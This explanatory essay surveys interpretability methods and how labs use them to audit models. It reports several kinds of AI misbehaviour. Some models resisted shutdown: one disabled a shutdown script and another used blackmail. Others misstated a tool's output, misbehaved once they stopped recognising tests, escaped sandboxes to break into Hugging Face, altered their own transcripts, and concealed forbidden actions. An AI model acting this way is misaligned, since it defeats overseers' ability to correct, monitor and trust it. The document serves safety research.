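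Blind tests can show whether an investigation reached the right answer, but most published uses of SAEs and circuits don't include one. In March 2025, Anthropic held an auditing game in which teams investigated a model with a planted hidden objective. The teams didn't know the objective, so they couldn't fit their analysis to it, and the organisers could check what they found. If the teams in such a game have different access to the model, comparing their results can also indicate which tools matter.

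### The toxic persona

OpenAI's best-known case concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had discovered when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on insecure code and it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect with wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

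To find the cause of the misalignment, the researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. They ran both versions on 44 test prompts, used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to describe the activations, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen. They then steered the models with the top 1,000 latents. Ten stood out because adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

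One of the ten latents responded to quotes from morally questionable characters and, in chats, to role-play jailbreaks. The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from those trained on correct advice. Several of the other latents concerned sarcasm, such as satirical advice to do something reckless.

These latents suggest an explanation. A model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the bad examples more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, along with the rest of its behaviour. However, no single latent reproduced the mix of bad behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire latent did produce factual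 errors.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examined the latents whose activity had fallen instead. The latent with the largest drop is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all the fine-tuned models without making them incoherent. Subtracting many of these latents had only a limited effect on the original model, so they seem to protect against misalignment, while the persona latents cause it.

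The pattern also appears in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classified the latents that changed most and found that the majority were unrelated to alignment. But in every model it examined, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while latents for refusal and empathetic language became less active. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a group of persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and tested them against matched random directions. Extracting the directions first gives better evidence that the persona precedes the misalignment, because a direction taken from an already misaligned model could be a result of the misalignment.

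### Whether OpenAI needed an autoencoder

Wang and colleagues wrote that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler ways of finding directions. Their account is useful, but they didn't measure the difference. They also found a much simpler clue to the misalignment in a reasoning model's written reasoning. When they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for insecure code, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". OpenAI considers such reasoning useful to read, but points out that it may not stay informative and that other models don't produce it. Fixing the misalignment didn't require an SAE either, since about 35 steps of training on secure code removed nearly all of it.

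The toxic persona latent gave an earlier warning than OpenAI's behavioural test. Its activity rose clearly when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared in the test at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. However, the team had chosen this latent by studying models that were already misaligned. The difference in mean activations between those models and the original might have given the same warning. Another simple method, a linear probe, beat latents in Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test.

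The SAE had a clearer advantage in another test, where Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, so someone reading those 100 descriptions could plausibly have noticed them without knowing what was wrong.

Still, the researchers knew what was wrong, and they acknowledge the case was relatively easy. The bad behaviour was common, a language model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes. An audit of an ordinary training run would have none of these advantages.

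### Attributing a behaviour to latents

The latents that change most may not cause the behaviour, and often there is no well-behaved version of the model to compare with. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use one model that behaves badly only some of the time. They collect good and bad replies to the same prompt and estimate how much each latent contributed to each reply.

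Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the direction of a latent. Let g be the gradient, which describes how the loss on a particular reply changes as the activation changes. The latent's attribution is

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The attribution approximates how much the loss would rise, and so how much less likely the reply would become, if the activation's reading along d were set to its average. Suppose the reading is 3, the average is 1, and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit of d. The attribution is then 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. As in attribution patching, one calculation of g covers all the latents, but the estimate is poor if the gradient changes much between the two readings.

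The researchers subtracted each latent's attribution for the good reply from its attribution for the bad one to isolate what distinguishes the two replies. They averaged this difference over 35 pairs of replies from a model trained on wrong health information, and over 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, the 100 latents with the highest averages included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 chosen by model diffing.

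Steering with one latent increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable agreement by 40 per cent, more than any other latent tested. This latent responds to heated political argument and promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". The link between the two behaviours is surprising and would be hard to guess from the replies alone. But the experiment compares two ways of choosing latents, so it does not show whether the dictionary helped. Judging that would require a comparison with steering by the difference between the average activations of good and bad replies, which a researcher could calculate from the pairs already in hand.

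### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Model diffing with an ordinary SAE has a blind spot. If the SAE learned from one version of a model, it may have no latent for a concept that exists only in the other. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of latents for both. For each token, it reads the activation x₁ from the model before training and x₂ from the model afterwards, and rebuilds both from the same latents f:

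f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)

x̂₁ = D₁f + c₁

x̂₂ = D₂f + c₂

Each latent has one strength and two directions, a column of D₁ and a column of D₂. If the columns are about equally long, the two models share the concept. If the D₁ column is near zero in length, the latent helps rebuild only the later model's activations, so training may have introduced the concept.

A crosscoder latent that appears to be new in the later model may be an artefact. Like the L1 penalty in SAEs, a crosscoder's sparsity penalty can cause shrinkage, which may reduce a weak direction to zero even though the earlier model represented the concept faintly. Researchers therefore need to check the latent on the earlier model before concluding that training created it.

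An ordinary SAE was enough for Wang and colleagues to study a short fine-tuning run. They expected that longer and broader training might require crosscoders, because the activations of the original and fine-tuned models would differ more. An ordinary SAE can also be enough when training makes an existing concept more active without adding a new one. In a crosscoder, such a concept would look shared between the two models, and the change would show only in how strongly it activates on particular prompts.

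### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the signs of a test

Anthropic found a change of this kind in a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with it, compares the final model with an earlier version from the later stages of training. The team used an SAE from the middle layer and checked that it reconstructed both versions about equally well. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the ten latents whose activation increased most were for fake or fictional content. On one set of tests, the team measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the increase there.

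This raised the worry that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. To check, the team subtracted 14 directions from the model's activations, one at a time. Ten were SAE latents and four were contrastive vectors. A contrastive vector is the difference between the activations on two opposing prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

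| Condition, on 100 tempting scenarios | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0% |
| Subtracting directions linked to tests or fiction | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Subtracting ten random latents | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unchanged | About 11% |

All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. The random latents are an important control because any strong change to a model's activations might make it careless. In a second set of tests, about research sabotage, harmful actions rose from zero to a few per cent. In a third, about financial crimes, they stayed at zero. Recognising a test therefore seems to explain some of the model's good behaviour, though not most of it. Anthropic couldn't completely rule out that its directions also contained something about ethics.

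Simpler tools revealed much of this. In over 80 per cent of the 100 scenarios, the unchanged model already wrote that it was being tested. The team also used a method that exaggerates the difference between two models' outputs without looking inside either. If an earlier model gives a token a score of 2 and the new one gives it 3, the method uses 4. This made the model point out the tests sooner and more often. Contrastive vectors also worked for the intervention. Subtracting one led the model to delete incriminating files in a scenario where it had previously refused and had not mentioned a test.

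The SAE mainly helped by showing which concepts had grown, without anyone having to name them beforehand. The same comparison found no latents for deception or secrecy. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic called its experiments "far from airtight", and an incomplete dictionary could easily miss such a concept.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes more cases. In one, a tool returned the wrong answer to a calculation, 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, as the tool's output. Latents related to deception were active, so the team suspected a deliberate lie. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's output.

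Yet the latents for deception were active after the model gave its answer. An activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, also described the reply as deceptive. So the model seems to have produced the answer through an ordinary process and then represented it as misleading. Without the graph, the deception latents would have suggested the wrong cause. A method that required less work also revealed that the model represented its answer as misleading. When the team had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

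In another case, the model was solving a geometry problem during training. It kept calculating 24, the correct answer, but writing 48, and its remarks became more distressed. The graph traced "48" to a latent that was already active while the model read the problem. Training had rewarded the wrong answer, and the model had apparently memorised it. Checking the answer key would have revealed the underlying error, but the graph adds evidence about how that error affected the model.

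Latents for panic and frustration were active in such episodes. The panic latent was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no visible distress, and in about 0.5 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes overall. The latent may detect something that isn't visible in the text, or its label may be too narrow.

During training, the team also tracked latents that represent being tested. One group was active for relevant reasons in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts, usually where the model also wrote that it suspected a test, so a text search would have found many of the same transcripts. The team compared versions of the model from different points in training and found no worrying trend like the one in Sonnet 4.5. Latents for AI in science fiction became less active on the tempting scenarios, and latents for uncertainty became more active on tests of honesty.

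To suppress test awareness, the team dropped sparse autoencoder latents and used only contrastive vectors. Subtracting one of these vectors moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, mostly cooperation with misuse, while harmful actions in the blackmail and sabotage scenarios stayed near zero. The choice of method suggests that researchers don't need a sparse autoencoder once they know which concept they want to suppress.

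Internal evidence matters most when the model's text doesn't reveal the problem. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists latents for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4a*, from the same summary, reports that representations of rule-breaking and concealment were often active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 also represents some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. These findings are a good reason to monitor activations as well as text, but they don't establish that a dictionary was necessary, since a probe for rule-breaking might also work.

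### Averaging over a turn

Investigators first have to find the relevant latents, which is difficult when a transcript activates millions. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the residual stream over a whole conversation turn and trains an SAE on the averages. Averaging largely cancels out details of particular words but preserves topic, tone and intent.

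In one example, a model answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The correct answer is 88. The most active latents in an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a latent for wrong answers to this type of puzzle.

Anthropic reported two comparisons of a turn-averaged SAE with an ordinary one on Qwen-2.5-7B, using a Claude model as judge. In the first, the judge read descriptions of the active latents and tried to pick the matching turn from ten. It was right 74 per cent of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95 per cent with the ordinary one, whose descriptions often include distinctive words from the turn. In the second, the judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of the turn 77 per cent of the time. The full paper gives 79.7 per cent for a similar comparison.

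Claude judged the completeness of the latents against a summary it had written from the text. For anything visible in a transcript, asking a language model for a summary is simpler. To be worth using, turn-averaged latents would have to reveal something the text doesn't.

Turn-averaged SAEs make attribution graphs much smaller. Der and colleagues traced a 14-turn conversation in which the model went from refusing to complying to repeating itself. The turn-averaged graph led from the repetition back to latents for jailbreaks and nuclear weapons, while the ordinary SAE's graph led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". Although the turn-averaged graphs were clearer, they predicted the measured effects of changing latents less accurately than the ordinary ones.

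### Looking at what a latent affects

Two latents can have nearly identical labels and very different effects. In an example from Anthropic, two transcoder latents were active on the word "green" when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The first connected to later latents for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second connected to latents for the numerical colour codes used in web design. When the team asked for green's code instead, suppressing the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

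To see whether such connections help in general, the team made ten groups of three to five similar latents, only one of which could steer the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to be the right one. The score was

normalised rank = (rank of the right latent − 1) / (number of latents − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.446, barely better than guessing, when given the usual information about a latent (the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes). Adding the latent's strongest downstream connections, adjusted for how often the latents are active together, improved the score to 0.355. In a group of four, that moves the right latent from an average position of about 2.3 to about 2.1. The gain is modest, and ten groups are too few to measure it precisely.

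The poor score without connections is a warning for safety investigators, who often choose latents by their labels. The team found several latents for desperation and tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than describing it, and only that one made the model resort to blackmail when the team increased its strength. An investigator can steer with each latent when there are only a handful of candidates, so downstream connections would be more useful for narrowing down thousands.

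## Whether full reverse-engineering is still the goal

The labs' funding choices are also evidence, because their researchers see failed experiments that nobody publishes and have to give up other work to continue a programme. By December 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both stopped treating reverse-engineering as their main goal. A lab can move away from a method because it works badly or because the lab has a more urgent problem that the method won't solve in time. Only the first reason counts against reverse-engineering. DeepMind's team gave reasons of both kinds, while Anthropic's emphasised urgency.

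### Google DeepMind's change of course

DeepMind's team said in March 2025 that it would give basic SAE research a lower priority, when it published its results on detecting harmful requests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that they thought SAEs had some use, but not enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. The team did not abandon SAEs, and released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month as this essay.

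Neel Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping they would provide an interpretable representation of any activation. The team measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and the scores improved. But nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be, or what a slightly lower error would make possible. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda admitted that he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year.

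The team learned more once it started testing SAEs on practical tasks. The SAEs were more useful for discovery than for detecting or steering known concepts. Nanda and colleagues now recommend starting from a goal that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. They suggest then choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

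In one of their examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal. The researchers told the model that it would shut down before it had finished them all, but left the shutdown script where the model could disable it. Sometimes it did, even when they asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that Gemini was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so the team didn't need to look inside the model. Confusion may not explain every model's behaviour, however, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted.

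Nanda and colleagues also doubt that complete reverse-engineering is achievable. In their view, a network has some clear structure that explains the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. They think interpretability research has succeeded by finding the clear structure and has made little progress on the heuristics. If this is right, even a perfect dictionary might give an explanation too long and irregular for anyone to use. But the team based this view on its interpretation of the field's record and didn't test it, and the view doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with more time.

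The team also thinks AGI could plausibly arrive fairly soon, which leaves less time for research that takes a long time to become useful. And models have begun to show behaviour that researchers could previously only theorise about, such as recognising safety tests. Both would be good reasons to change course even if SAEs had worked much better.

### Whether usefulness is the right test

Some critics objected to choosing research by its expected impact. In the discussion of the essay, one argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to predict how the greatest ones will be useful. The critic gave the example of Newton, who could hardly have foreseen how mechanics would change the world. The critic also worried that much of AI safety research had settled for small reductions in risk and no longer aimed to solve the problem, but considered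 pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of that work. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from such small steps.

The DeepMind team accepted part of this objection in advance. Its members thought undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, but disagreed about how much of it to do. They wanted some of the field to continue it, but expected too many researchers to choose it because it appeals to them most. They advise exploring freely for a fixed period, often only two weeks, and then looking for a task that confirms the findings are real and useful.

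The critics' argument is strongest against the short deadline. More than a year passed between Anthropic's toy models of superposition and its first large dictionary, and a team that checked for useful results every two weeks might have given up. The team that set the deadline does allow longer periods for some work, such as designing new architectures.

The argument is weaker against proxy tasks in general, since a proxy task can test understanding for its own sake. For example, OpenAI's researchers correctly predicted that their weight-sparse model would fail on long nested lists. The prediction had little practical value, but it tested their understanding of the model because it could have turned out wrong.

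### OpenAI and Goodfire

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the company's work on large autoencoders and weight-sparse transformers, defended the original goal in a forum post in December 2025. One argument was that researchers often can't tell from outward behaviour which explanation is right, such as whether a model is scheming, and that knowing the mechanism makes this much easier. Another was that future systems will differ from current ones, and that researchers who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

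Changing the prompt was enough to settle the Gemini case, but it might not be enough for a model that concealed its reasons. Gao's argument is therefore a good reason to want full understanding, but it leaves open whether researchers can achieve it. Gao's best evidence, the small circuits in weight-sparse models, comes from models far less capable than frontier models.

OpenAI's dealings with Goodfire in 2026 arose from a more immediate need to explain security breaches. In July, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Information, a technology news site, reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire while staff were trying to explain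 that summer's breaches. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

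The possible price suggests that OpenAI's leaders took interpretability seriously, but not that they were betting on complete reverse-engineering. There is one hint that they might have been in The Information's newsletter from the same day, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. It reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who thinks the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than people had feared. The agreement itself, however, is for monitoring and debugging.

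The investigation of the July break-in shows why a lab might want such help. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the evaluators from METR and Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation" or "interpretability". The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found that they had made small alterations in about 7 per cent of those it evaluated. METR also couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

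This is only a limited reason to read activations. OpenAI said that its existing monitor of written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. How much current tools would have revealed is also unclear. As Henry notes, DeepMind's team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. This counts against the methods in the same cases that make the need for them urgent.

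### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic announced its own change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models fully, but Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe what a model is doing at different levels of abstraction. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

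One stated reason is that reading a model's text may become less reliable for catching problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's reasoning happens only in its activations, monitors will have to read those activations.

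Another reason is that models have started to misbehave in ways that matter outside the lab. Lindsey mentions models that attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. Answering these questions about one incident doesn't require a complete description of the model.

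These reasons are about urgency, so they don't show that full decomposition is impossible or that the work so far failed. A nearly complete account of a model would greatly help both monitoring and investigations, so a team that expected to have one within 18 months would have little reason to set the goal aside. The update is therefore evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect one soon, but only weak evidence about whether anyone could eventually produce one.

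The two labs also differ in how they choose projects. According to Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind, Jack Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a finished explanation but not particularly helpful during the research. Lindsey's small team usually starts with a puzzling behaviour and tries many methods until it understands that behaviour. Nanda and colleagues considered the team unusually successful at this, so a lab can move away from full reverse-engineering without giving up curiosity-driven research.

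### Natural language autoencoders

Two of Anthropic's tools from 2026 show what an activation contains without tracing how the model computed it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the first, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but its compressed form is a passage of ordinary text.

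An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation x and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation:

description = verbalizer(x)

x̂ = reconstructor(description)

Training minimizes the difference between x̂ and x. Text is made of discrete words, so gradients can't flow back through it as they do through an SAE's latents. The researchers instead use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. The verbalizer can learn this way without being given correct descriptions.

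Suppose an activation represents a nurse asking about night shifts. If the verbalizer describes it only as "a medical question", the reconstructor can recover only what medical questions have in common. Adding the user's job and the topic of shift work should bring the reconstruction closer to the original, so training should favor descriptions that include them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions revealed traits such as a user's occupation or gender when the context implied them. The descriptions became more informative during training on all three models tested, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

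The main practical test was an automated audit, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with an NLA did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. This addresses the DeepMind team's criticism of an earlier auditing game, where some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search because participants had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents. But researchers had planted the problem in both tests, and a flaw that arises in ordinary training may be harder to recognise.

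Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs before the release of Opus 4.6. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, even though it hadn't written that. The team checked its case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability tools and changes to the prompts.

Such checks are necessary because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable. A plausible guess can improve the reconstruction on average, so if most activations about night shifts come from conversations with nurses, the verbalizer may write "nurse" even when the user is a security guard. In principle, the two models could also develop a private code, with wording that carries information a human reader would miss. An SAE's label can be wrong too, but researchers can check it against the latent's activity across many texts. An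 NLA writes a new description each time, so it has no fixed unit to check this way.

Reading everything with an NLA would also take a lot of computation. If each description were 100 tokens long, describing every activation at one layer of a 100,000-token transcript would mean generating 10 million tokens with a model as large as the original, so an investigator would have to choose which activations to describe. Even a correct description of an activation doesn't explain which earlier steps produced it or whether later layers use it.

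### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs far less computation per reading. For an activation in a middle layer, it lists tokens that name the concepts represented there. Anthropic introduced it in a paper on what the company calls a mental workspace in Claude, which holds thoughts that don't appear in the model's output.

A simple way to get such a list is to multiply the activation by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. This leaves out everything the later layers would do to the activation. The J-lens takes their effect into account by using Jacobians, which measure the effects of small changes. A Jacobian normally depends on the text, so the method calculates it at a large number of token positions and averages the results:

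J = average of the Jacobians over all sampled positions

readout = Jx

Each layer needs only one such J. Once researchers have calculated it, reading an activation takes a single matrix multiplication.

The original lens has a weakness: it counts every position equally, although some give very noisy results. Suppose that increasing one entry of the activation by 1 raises the score of "Texas" by 2 at nine positions but lowers it by 28 at a noisy tenth. The average is (9 × 2 − 28) / 10 = −1, so the lens would treat that entry as evidence against "Texas". Without the tenth position, the average would be 2.

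In October 2026, Anthropic published the J++ lens, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey's refinement of the earlier lens. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly remove clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also takes its method of running the backward passes from a variant called the R-lens, and it filters spurious tokens out of the readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the old lens.

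The main test was whether a lens reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, like "Texas" in the Dallas example. The J++ lens did so more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Anthropic presents this as preliminary work, but the J-lens is already part of other research. Shone and Dunlap, for instance, used J-lens readings, along with example texts and automatic descriptions, to choose neurons for safety tasks.

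Even with better averaging, a single matrix used for every text can't represent a direction that has one effect in computer code and the opposite effect in a conversation. The readings are also lists of tokens, which suit a concept such as Texas better than a plan or a relation between several people. When "Texas" tops the list, researchers still have to intervene on the model to find out whether its answer depends on that concept, and trace a circuit to find out how the model arrived at it.
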